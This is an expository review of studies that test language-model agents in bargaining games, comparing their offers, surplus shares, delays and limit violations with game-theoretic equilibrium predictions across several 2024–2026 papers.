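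The main risk of delegating a purchase to an agent has shifted since 2024, when the worry was that the agent would pay more than its owner could afford. By the time of the Yale tournament, a well-instructed agent seldom did that, but the price it got depended heavily on which model was selling. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 11.6% of the surplus when it bought from o3, while o3 captured 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. On a bicycle with $40 of surplus, the first buyer would save about $5 and the second about $25, though both agents would have followed their instructions.

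These figures are for models from 2025. By the time Yale publicised the tournament in December 2026, all five models were more than a year old, and Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) called them "five leading AI models" without naming them.

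## How model behaviour compares with equilibrium predictions

A tournament can show that one model bargains better than another, but not how far the winner is from the best possible play. To measure that, researchers specify every rule of a game, calculate what fully rational players would do, and have models play it. The benchmark is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. When one side has private information, researchers generally use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides also draw consistent conclusions from the moves they see. In 2026, Liang and Xu published a large study of this kind, with nine models and 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract.

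### A contract with hidden demand

In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Consumer demand is uncertain, and unsold units are worth nothing. A high-demand buyer expects demand for about 80 units and a low-demand buyer for about 40, give or take 10. The buyer knows its own type, while the seller knows only that the two types are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. As in Rubinstein's model, each side has a discount factor for delay, and both sides know both factors. Liang and Xu used four combinations, listed here with the buyer's factor first: 0.9 and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and 0.9 and 0.4.

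Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu solved this game in 2015 for negotiations that the seller opens, and Liang and Xu worked out the case in which the buyer opens. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The last unit ordered costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering only if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units for a high-demand buyer, with an expected surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units for a low-demand buyer, with a surplus of about $961.
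2. If the seller knew the buyer's type, they would agree on that quantity at once and divide the surplus by Rubinstein's formula, which favours the more patient side.
3. Because the seller doesn't know, a high-demand buyer may pose as a low-demand one and order 40 units on that buyer's terms. It would sell practically all 40, while a real low-demand buyer expects to sell only 36, so the pose is worth an extra $239. But it also gives up the buyer's share of the additional $1,200 of surplus that an order of 80 would create. If the buyer opens and both factors are 0.9, that share is worth $632, so honesty pays. If the buyer's factor is 0.4, it is worth only $188, so posing pays.
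4. An impatient low-demand buyer therefore has to prove its type. It orders fewer than 40 units, few enough that a high-demand buyer would gain nothing by copying it.
5. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its type and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

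### Nearly all of the value, but slowly

The models received all these numbers and the profit formulas, but no advice on what to offer. In the main experiment, each model bargained with itself 240 times. The table shows efficiency, the share of the maximum surplus that the two sides realised together, both before and after discounting for delay. A deal counts as loss-making if at least one side expects to lose money on it.

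| | Deal rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Fewer than two extra rounds account for most of the drop to 66.2%. Suppose the two sides split $100 evenly but agree in round three instead of round one. If both discount factors are 0.9, the $100 is worth $81. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is still 0.9, the buyer's $50 shrinks to $8 and the seller's to $40.50, so more than half of the value is gone. The loss is real only if delay reduces value at the rate given in the prompt. Two programs can exchange ten offers in a few minutes, and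 Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

The discounted figure also depends on who gets the money. In this example, the total would be worth $22.50 if the impatient buyer took $90 of the $100 in round three, and $74.50 if the patient seller did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the lowest discounted efficiency of the nine models, 50.8%. It was the slowest, at 3.75 rounds, but its buyers also took 91% of the surplus in self-play, and the buyer was the less patient side in half of the conditions.

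The more capable flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) created more value and made fewer losing deals than the baseline models, but they were no faster. Among the baseline models, the losing deals came mostly from the two that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, was 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. The buyer's limit is harder to check than the seller's, which is just $30 times the quantity. For example, a low-demand buyer that orders 40 units might count on $2,400 in sales, but its expected revenue is $2,161, so a payment of $2,300 would look profitable but lose $139 on average.

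Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to sellers' opening offers. Sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about midway between 40 and 80 and wrong for both types of buyer. Buyers who opened came much closer, with averages of 77.8 and 41.6 units. But negotiations lasted about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99), so badly chosen quantities can't be the main cause. The two sides more likely spent the time haggling over the payment. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling both sides that the proposer gets the larger share, which gives a responder a reason to refuse and make its own proposal.

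The models also divided the surplus more evenly than rational players would. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share is about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40.2%. When the discount factors were swapped, the equilibrium share was 91% and the models' buyers got 70.9%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares to patience, but the four variables in their analysis together explain only 15% of the variation.

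Bluffing is a more specific test of strategic reasoning, and the models' bluffing varied with the buyer's factor in the wrong direction. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' private reasoning turn by turn and found high-demand buyers posing as low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8%, against 1.3% for the reverse. So the models bluffed mainly as the type that has something to hide, but they did so least often when the buyer's factor was low, which is when the $239 is worth having.

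### An earlier match with theory

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google (2024) reported in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that models bargained much as theory predicts. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over one item with fairly light instructions. In the first experiment, each side knew only its own limit. The models made a deal in about 92% of the cases where the buyer's limit was higher than the seller's and in about 5% of the cases where it was lower. To get these results, the researchers had to add repeated reminders that the limit was absolute, because in early trials the models sometimes treated their minimum as a target.

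Deng and colleagues report that the models realised 92.7% of the possible gains, above a theoretical ceiling of about 74%, though they caution that the ceiling applies to a different setting. Even if it did apply, exceeding it would be odd evidence of rationality, because rational players shade their offers and lose some deals as a result. A pair that exceeds the ceiling has probably shaded too little.

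In the second experiment, the buyer and seller knew each other's limits. Under these conditions, Rubinstein's model predicts that the seller, who opens, gets the same share of the surplus however large it is. The researchers kept the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's limit in steps to $2,900. Once the limit reached $2,000, the seller's share settled at around 63% when the instructions called for patience and 78% when they described busy agents who wanted a quick deal. In the model, the opener's share is 1/(1 + d), where d is the discount factor, so these shares imply discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28.

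The models never received a discount factor, so these numbers only restate the prices. Any share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some factor. The results could have contradicted the theory on two points, the steadiness of the share and the effect of impatience, but they matched its predictions on both. However, a seller that habitually took about three fifths of the surplus would also produce a steady share. Deng and colleagues describe the match as qualitative and the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

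Their last result, that models exploit private information, has held up less well. The seller's share had fallen from 78% to about 50% when the buyer knew both limits and the seller knew only its own. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the less informed side did better. Sellers took 62% to 68% of the surplus when only the buyer knew both limits, and buyers took 58% to 70% when only the seller knew them. The uninformed side opened with demands beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of the trials, while the informed side opened more softly and conceded more. However, the rules differed in this study, where both sides submitted prices at the same time and traded at the midpoint. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also caution that the theory they cite covers related games, not this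 one.

### When both sides know the limits

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied information more systematically with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model bargained with itself over a single item. The researchers used 15 pairs of limits, all with a bargaining zone, and ran each pair once with the seller opening and once with the buyer opening. Each side knew its own limit and was told either nothing more ("least" information), that a profitable deal existed ("coarse"), or the other side's exact limit ("full"). Delay did not reduce the payoffs. The conversation ended after two, four or six messages, and whoever sent the last message could only accept or refuse.

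In equilibrium under these rules, an opener with full information about the game should take nearly the whole surplus, whether there are two, four or six messages. With two messages, the opener makes the only offer, and the responder gains by accepting anything better than nothing. With four or six, the opener also makes the last offer and loses nothing by waiting for it.

In the shortest conversations, several models did that. GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the surplus as a seller when it opened and 0.4% when the buyer opened. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal as 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share, so an even split scores 1 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19. GPT-6 Sol's deals averaged 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six, while Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 0.24 and 0.92. These models used the advantage of the final offer when they could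 make it immediately, but not when it was several messages away. All runs used a low reasoning setting, and the models might have worked backwards from the deadline if they had reasoned for longer.

Grok 4.7 stayed near the equilibrium. With six messages, it took 98.7% of the surplus as an opening seller, and its deals averaged a score of 0.17. Each model had instructions to maximise its own gain, and by that standard Grok 4.7 as opener did better than the models that split evenly. A market designer who wants balanced deals has reason to rate this result lower.

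Whether moving from coarse to full information improves outcomes therefore depends on the measure. For Grok 4.7 with six messages, the deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the splits became far less even. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the average score rose for seven of the ten models and fell for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. Late demands may partly explain the fall for GPT-5.1. With full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations went to a last offer, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse information, and in 13 of the 17 the opener demanded more than in its previous proposal.

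Tests that gave exact limits to only one side help explain why studies disagree about the value of information. When bargaining was limited to two messages and the seller made the opening offer, sellers who alone knew both sides' limits earned more than under coarse information, for all ten models. When the buyer opened, the same knowledge left sellers' gains unchanged or lower for nine of the ten, since a seller who can only accept or refuse an offer has no use for the buyer's limit.

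Full information also removed one outright error. Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, tried to accept a losing price in 8 of 90 negotiations under least information, 5 of 90 under coarse information and none under full information. The software blocked these trades. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its private note that it should reject the offer. In one, a buyer with a limit of $41.40 accepted $55 while using the right limit in its note, correctly calculating a loss of $13.60 and concluding that it should refuse.

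### Rules for the conversation

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests whether stricter rules bring models closer to efficient outcomes, using two small Llama models and 30 trials per condition. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a combined value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The agents negotiate under one of three conditions: they talk freely, they use a fixed format for offers and acceptances, or they use that format and a program checks each message before delivering it.

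In free conversation, successful deals averaged 75% efficiency for Llama 3.1 8B and 76% for Llama 4 Scout, about what an even split gives. The format raised Scout's average to 84% but the smaller model's only to 76%. Checking the messages raised the smaller model's average to 78% and cut the standard deviation of its results from 0.152 to 0.083. The format also raised the deal rate to 100%, from 90% for the smaller model and 93% for Scout. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed, so part of that gain is an artefact. In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. The researchers suspect that both the difficulty of the task and a flaw in the set-up contributed.

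They also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is then the best strategy whatever the others do, so mistakes can be identified without knowing the opponents. Scout, with a value of 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller model did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Its errors did not reduce its payoff, because its rivals' values were 40 and 65 and it won every time. But a bid of 75 would have missed a gain of 10 if a rival had bid 80, and a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5 if a rival had bid 95.

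### When a departure from equilibrium is a mistake

Bargaining rarely has a strategy that is best against every opponent. A buyer that pays more than its expected revenue has made a mistake whoever the seller is, but most other departures from equilibrium are harder to judge, because equilibrium play is only guaranteed to be the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. For example, when two sides split $100 with discount factors of 0.9, the responder in Rubinstein's model accepts $47.37. But if the other side would settle for $40 in the next round, refusing is worth 0.9 × $60, or $54, so accepting would be a mistake. The extra rounds in the supply-chain study reduce the total to be divided, so they can't have left both sides better off than in equilibrium, but each side may still have been replying sensibly to the other.

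There may also be more than one equilibrium. The buyer opens half of the negotiations in the main experiment. For these, Liang and Xu prove that their equilibrium exists but don't claim that it is the only one. That equilibrium depends on what the seller would conclude from offers that no buyer makes in equilibrium.

When a game has several equilibria, players can each choose reasonably and still get a bad result. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. In a simpler case with one buyer and one seller, the buyer will pay up to $80, the seller will accept $40 or more, and both know these limits. If both name $50, or both name $70, neither gains by changing their price. But if the buyer names $50 and the seller names $70, they don't trade, even though each price is part of an equilibrium. When the exact limits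 became public in the auctions, sellers asked for more with every model, and buyers offered less with all but one. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%, and Grok 4.7 realised 62.1%, down from 97.4%.

The supply-chain benchmark's formula for dividing the surplus also assumes that offers can continue forever, whereas the models knew that talks ended after ten rounds. If both sides know the buyer's type and both discount factors are 0.9, working back from the tenth offer gives the opener 34% of the surplus instead of 53%, because the other side makes the last offer. The limit hardly matters when one factor is 0.4. For two patient players, however, the assumption of unlimited rounds may explain some of the gap between the models' behaviour and the benchmark.

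One way around these difficulties is to look for the best strategy against actual opponents. Researchers can script the counterparty and calculate the best reply to it, as Zhang and colleagues do in TERMS-Bench. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, instead treat each model as a strategy, estimate how the models fare against one another, and look for equilibria in the choice of model. Liang and Xu's results for the three flagship models allow a small version of this second analysis. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus for every pairing.

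| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as both the strongest of the three models in cross-play and the furthest from the benchmark. As a buyer, it averaged 66.7% of the surplus, against about 45% in equilibrium. The distance is the average share minus that 45%, so the buyer with the highest share is always the furthest away. Gemini's average is also raised by purchases from Qwen3-Max, a weak seller, which Qwen3-Max's own cross-play average excludes. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max got a larger share than Gemini.

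A company choosing a buying agent from these three would pick Qwen3-Max whatever the seller used. A seller facing Qwen3-Max would pick GPT-5.2, which keeps 40.9% of the surplus, over Gemini 3 Pro, which keeps 38.8%. GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max is therefore the equilibrium of this small game, though the two-point gap between the sellers could easily close with more data. The shares also don't account for delay, and a buyer in a hurry might not want Qwen3-Max because it is the slowest of the nine models.

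## Negotiations over several issues and many turns

When a bicycle sale involves only the price, every concession costs the seller money, and the only question is whether she conceded too much. Most contracts also cover delivery dates, warranties or working hours, and the two sides rarely care about each of these equally. A good negotiator concedes on issues that matter less to it to protect those that matter more. Bargaining over several issues therefore tests goal consistency better than haggling over a price, because the negotiator has to apply its priorities to every package offered as well as respect a limit. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, includes job offers in which a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonuses, start date, location and benefits together, so neither can judge an offer by the salary alone.

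### A lease with two issues

Suppose a landlord and a tenant negotiate the monthly rent, from $500 to $1,500, and the number of days a year the tenant may sublet the flat, from 0 to 10. Davidson and colleagues used these ranges in their games. On each issue, a side scores 10 points for its favourite value, 0 for its least favourite, and proportionally in between. Suppose also that rent makes up 70% of the landlord's payoff and subletting 30%, while the tenant's weights are the reverse. At $1,200 and three days, the landlord scores 7 on each issue, for a total payoff of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.

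| Deal | Landlord's payoff | Tenant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and 5 days | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $1,500 and 10 days | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| $1,200 and 3 days | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| $1,100 and 1 day | 6.9 | 1.9 |

If the landlord and tenant meet in the middle on both issues, each gets 5. If the tenant pays the full $1,500 and may sublet for all ten days, each gets 7. A $100 increase in rent raises the landlord's payoff by 0.7 and lowers the tenant's by 0.3, while an extra day of subletting raises the tenant's by 0.7 and lowers the landlord's by 0.3. Exchanging one for the other leaves both sides 0.4 better off. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. It isn't possible in price haggling because, as *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) points out, haggling usually involves a single issue on which the two sides want opposite things.

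A negotiator can also lose track of her priorities without breaching any limit. Suppose the landlord proposes $1,200 with three days, and then $1,100 with one day. The second offer is worse for both sides, although it looks like a fair exchange because she gives something on rent and asks for something on subletting. Her payoff falls from 7.0 to 6.9, and the tenant's from 3.0 to 1.9. Economists call such a deal dominated, because another available deal is better for at least one side and worse for neither.

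The payoffs alone don't show whether she misapplied her own priorities or wrongly believed that the tenant cared only about rent. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what she believed about the tenant's priorities. When the negotiator is a language model, the researcher can at least ask it what the other side's priorities are.

### Private notes and public offers

In 2024, Davidson and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other over one or two issues. In each turn, a model wrote a private note listing an acceptable value for each issue, and then a public message, each up to 64 words long. Both models scored zero if they did not settle every issue within ten rounds. On some issues the two sides' interests coincided. For example, both might score highest with the longest possible lease, but each model was given only its own payoff table. Each model negotiated with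 a copy of itself (self-play) and with the other models (cross-play), taking both roles and both starting positions.

The two faithfulness scores came from the notes. Internal faithfulness measures whether offers match the terms the model has just called acceptable, and external faithfulness measures whether they match what it thinks the other side would accept. The external measure is somewhat harsh, since a landlord who is unsure what the other side would accept has good reason to leave a margin.

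Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed a qualifying test that required one agreement in ten attempts. The table shows the self-play results for the other six models. An agreement here means that both models' notes listed the same terms.

| Model | Internal faithfulness | External faithfulness | Agreement rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 28% | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 46% | 6.3 |
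| Cohere Command | 0.85 | 0.76 | 36% | 7.9 |
| Cohere Command-light | 0.84 | 0.78 | 49% | 8.2 |
| Claude 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 61% | 8.5 |
| Google chat-bison | 0.79 | 0.61 | 19% | 9.4 |

GPT-4 was the most faithful model overall but had the second-lowest agreement rate. Faithfulness to its notes can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 had the same internal faithfulness score and agreed much more often. Early trials, in which the prompts did not show the round number, offer a better clue. Two copies of GPT-4 would quickly reach nearby offers, such as $900 and $1,000, then move towards the middle in small steps, through $925 and $942, without ever agreeing. Showing the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost half, so Davidson and colleagues showed it in all the main games. GPT-4 still used nearly all ten rounds on average.

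When GPT-4 did reach a deal, the terms were often good. On single issues where both sides wanted the same thing, its deals achieved 99% of the maximum payoff. Claude 2 closed more of these negotiations but achieved only 61%. On the lease-length table, that corresponds to agreeing on about 24 months when both sides wanted 36. No model was good at conceding on one issue to gain on another. In two-issue games like the rental example, completed deals gave each side between 45% and 56% of the maximum, while splitting every issue evenly gives 50%. GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5% of those games.

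Davidson and colleagues call GPT-3.5 the strongest negotiator overall in cross-play. Against GPT-4, it took 57% of the payoff in completed games where the two sides' interests were purely opposed. Its lead was clearest in games with one such issue, where it averaged 0.34 per game, counting failures as zero, against 0.27 for GPT-4. With two opposed issues it averaged only 0.19, behind Claude 2, GPT-4 and Command. In two-issue games with room for cooperation, it averaged 0.26, about the same as Claude 2's 0.25. GPT-3.5's internal faithfulness in cross-play was 0.90, close to GPT-4's 0.88, so faithfulness to its notes can't explain why it did better.

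These models are long out of date. The study's measures only partly support the conclusion that they often accepted dominated offers and failed to keep consistent goals. Davidson and colleagues did not measure how often models accepted dominated offers. If the phrase means accepting something worse than no deal, their games could not have revealed it. Failing to agree scored zero and the payoff tables contained no negative values, so every complete deal was at least as good as none. If it means agreeing on terms when other terms would have suited both sides better, the payoffs do support the claim. For example, a 24-month lease is dominated when both sides want 36 months. But the payoffs cover only the final deals, and the study doesn't report which better offers the models had turned down.

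The evidence for inconsistent goals is also partial. Internal scores of 0.79 to 0.91 mean that between 9% and 21% of offers contradicted a note the model had just written, although some of these lapses may be reading errors, since GPT-3.5 extracted the offers from the messages. Each comparison covers a single turn. The models also wrote each note without seeing their earlier ones, because this arrangement had produced the most agreements in trials. A landlord whose notes fell from $1,300 to $1,100 to $900, with offers to match, would get a perfect score. The measure therefore can't establish whether a model pursued the same goal throughout the negotiation.

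### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator can't make good trades without some idea of the other side's priorities. In a small additional test, Davidson and colleagues let GPT-3.5 see the other side's payoffs, and its agreement rate rose only from 40% to 42.5%. But those games offered no gains from trading across issues, so the information was of little use. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test at Salesforce for *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, using negotiations with many possible trades.

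Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms to settle, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, car model and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities and advised them to always demand something in return for what the other side needed most. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. The payoffs below range from 0, for walking away, to 1, for a side's ideal contract.

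| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain because it is less than twice its standard error. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and found nearly the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016). It is safe to conclude that the list did not help the seller.

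These payoffs are averages over completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the informed seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56, because more failed talks offset the better terms. Each side's walk-away value was set at its worst permitted contract, so any contract within both sides' ranges was at least as good as no deal. However, the no-deal rate varied a lot by chance. The same uninformed set-up produced a rate of 13% in one batch and 5% in another.

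To test whether the models understood the other side, Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the models' private reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers, whose prompts listed the seller's priorities, were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. Before any offer, one of them noted that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual service contracts, which were the seller's top three priorities. This buyer's accuracy mainly shows that it used the list in its prompt. Models without the list had to infer priorities from the conversation, and they did better than chance but clearly worse than the informed ones.

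The turn-level analysis looks for the point at which this knowledge went to waste. For each new offer, the researchers calculated two numbers, with every term rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

concession = sum of all moves in the direction the other side is believed to want

own gain = average move, in one's own preferred direction, on one's most important terms

Suppose a seller's two most important terms are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. The seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and cuts it from 0.8 to 0.6, a concession of 0.2. If the same offer also cuts the allowance from 0.5 to 0.2, the seller's own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2, or +0.05. If the allowance stays at 0.5, the own gain is −0.1, because the seller has given up 0.2 on price and gained nothing on the allowance.

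On turns where a side made a concession, its own gain averaged near zero or negative. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a side that opens with high demands has to lower them, and the measure weights all of a side's top terms equally. The comparison between conditions is more informative. With Qwen3, each role got the least in return for its concessions when it alone had the list. Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they believed the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both roles were accommodating, so only the sellers' behaviour appears stable across the two models.

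The final contracts reflected this accommodation. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a meaningfully higher price in return, as the average difference was less than $1,000. The instructions may be partly responsible, because both sides were told that "making a deal is important" and urged to converge, though they were also warned against making concessions without compensation.

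The opening price predicted the final price much better than the weight either side put on price. In an efficient deal, the side that cares more about price would usually get a better price and concede on other terms in return. In the 123 sedan sales that the researchers examined, the final price was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about it. The opening price therefore seems to have worked as an anchor. It may have come partly from the prompt, which used $35,000 for a truck as an example. Price made up only 17% of the buyers' utility, so the anchor can't explain the whole contract.

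As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to write down a trade before every offer: one thing to concede, one thing to demand and a package combining them. With informed models, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%, and the contracts that were agreed were no closer to the efficient frontier (a distance of 0.058, against 0.053 without the plan). In one example of how the plans could go wrong, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each package made sense on its own, but the seller's reply reduced the allowance the buyer had just asked for and ignored the offered down payment. Because both sides used the template, the experiment can't establish whether a negotiator who plans trades would do better against one who does not.

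Deng and colleagues found that a buyer who knew the seller's limit got a better price. A limit is easier to use than a list of priorities, because it is a price the buyer can aim for, whereas priorities help only a negotiator who can build a trade from them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in negotiations among five parties, one of them a secret saboteur. Models soon identified the saboteur, but this raised the agreement rate significantly only when their instructions also explained how to use the knowledge.

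### Following the buyer's intentions

The Salesforce experiment supplied the other side's priorities, which real counterparties seldom reveal. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can follow a buyer's intentions from the conversation alone. Working with Alibaba, they extracted a list of intentions from 10,000 conversations on a second-hand marketplace. They then had a language model write buyers' messages to match chosen intentions, for 3,014 tasks based on real listings. At each turn, the tested model had to pick the buyer's intention from 20 options.

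The scores were low. Qwen2.5-72B did best, with an F1 score of 55% in three-turn conversations. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true intentions it finds. GPT-5's chat version scored between 46% and 52%, depending on the length of the conversation.

Some of the errors probably come from the labels. Models were right 83% to 87% of the time on clear questions, such as whether a product was authentic, but only 18% of the time on greetings. Several labels probably fitted the same message, since the models are unlikely to have had trouble recognising a greeting. Other labels, such as "IgnoreInappropriateRequest," seem to describe a seller's response more than a buyer's intention.

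Wang and colleagues report that scores rose slightly at three turns and fell in longer conversations, and they conclude that extra turns amplify inconsistency. But every model's score on conversations of four or more turns was within about two points of its score on two-turn conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was higher. The test therefore provides little evidence that models lose track of a conversation as it gets longer, at least over so few turns. It also doesn't test bargaining itself, since the models classified messages but made no offers.

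### What reasoning adds

Many recent models let users switch reasoning on or off. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes in three games. Models played with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide items that each values differently. In Air Balloon Survival, they choose which items to keep within a weight limit. In Clean Up, they rearrange objects on two grids, each visible to only one player, until the grids match.

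Reasoning raised GPT-5's average score from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100 and Claude 4's from 62.6 to 86.6. It also raised GPT-5's cost, but the paper describes the increase inconsistently, both as nearly 400% and as almost four times the original cost, which would be an increase of almost 300%. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 15.1, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary version. The two models were trained differently, so the lower score may be due to the training rather than the reasoning.

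The scores measure bargaining ability less directly than the games' descriptions suggest. Each score is the product of how often the models followed the rules and how good the outcomes were, so a model can improve just by making fewer formatting errors. The quality measures also reward outcomes that are good for both sides, and players in half of the Deal or No Deal games had explicit instructions to maximise their joint total. In a sample transcript, the players tell each other what they value, which helps them cooperate but would be risky when bargaining with a stranger. Most of Claude 4's improvement from reasoning came from Air Balloon Survival, which involves a harder calculation. Its English score there rose from 26.2 to 83.8, compared with a rise from 90.1 to 94.4 in Deal or No Deal.

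Hakimov and colleagues also conclude that reasoning enables real strategic adaptation over several turns. To study this, they counted words such as "maybe" and "however" in the reasoning before the first turn, when the model has nothing from the other side to adapt to yet. This analysis can show how a model plans, but not whether it later revises the plan sensibly.

Sarker and colleagues provide more direct evidence that reasoning helps models keep to their limits. In their games, five parties negotiated five issues, and each had a private minimum for the total value of a deal. When copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played without reasoning, 45.9% of their agreements gave at least one party less than its minimum, but none did when they used reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share fell from 67.8% to 14.7%. Reasoning also reduced the overall agreement rate, but the number of valid agreements rose, from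 about 32% of all games to about 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Davidson and colleagues could not detect this kind of acceptance error in their games, and they tested much older models.

### Fifty turns and a limited purse

A model has little time to drift from a plan in a ten-round negotiation. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) uses a card game that lasts 50 to 60 turns, based on the German game *Kuhhandel*. Four players collect sets of four matching animal cards. They can buy cards at auction, or place money face down to challenge another player who holds the same animal. The opponent can either take the money unseen and give up the card, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so players can bluff.

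The final score is the total value of a player's complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth 1,250 altogether score 3,750, while two sets worth 1,800 altogether score 3,600. A card's value therefore depends on what the player already holds. A player with a consistent goal should bid little for a card that starts a set and much more for one that completes it, so different bids don't show that the player's goal has changed.

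Seven inexpensive models and three simple programs played 242 games. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first in the main ranking, winning 72.9% of its games. A program that tracks every card and estimates how much money each opponent has left came second, ahead of the other six models. Another program, which just tries to complete sets, ranked above five of the seven models. The programs had an advantage because they received exact data, while the models had to follow the game from text, using a private scratchpad. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, so the results may understate how well they could play with more reasoning.

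Some models failed to account for how much money they had. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged an opponent for a goose when it had no money cards, and the opponent could beat the empty offer with ten coins. It also bid more than it owned in 1.2% of auctions, the highest rate of any player. The programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did this. These errors are too rare to explain the whole gap in results, but they are clear failures to respect a limit, since a player can check its own money without knowing anything about its opponents.

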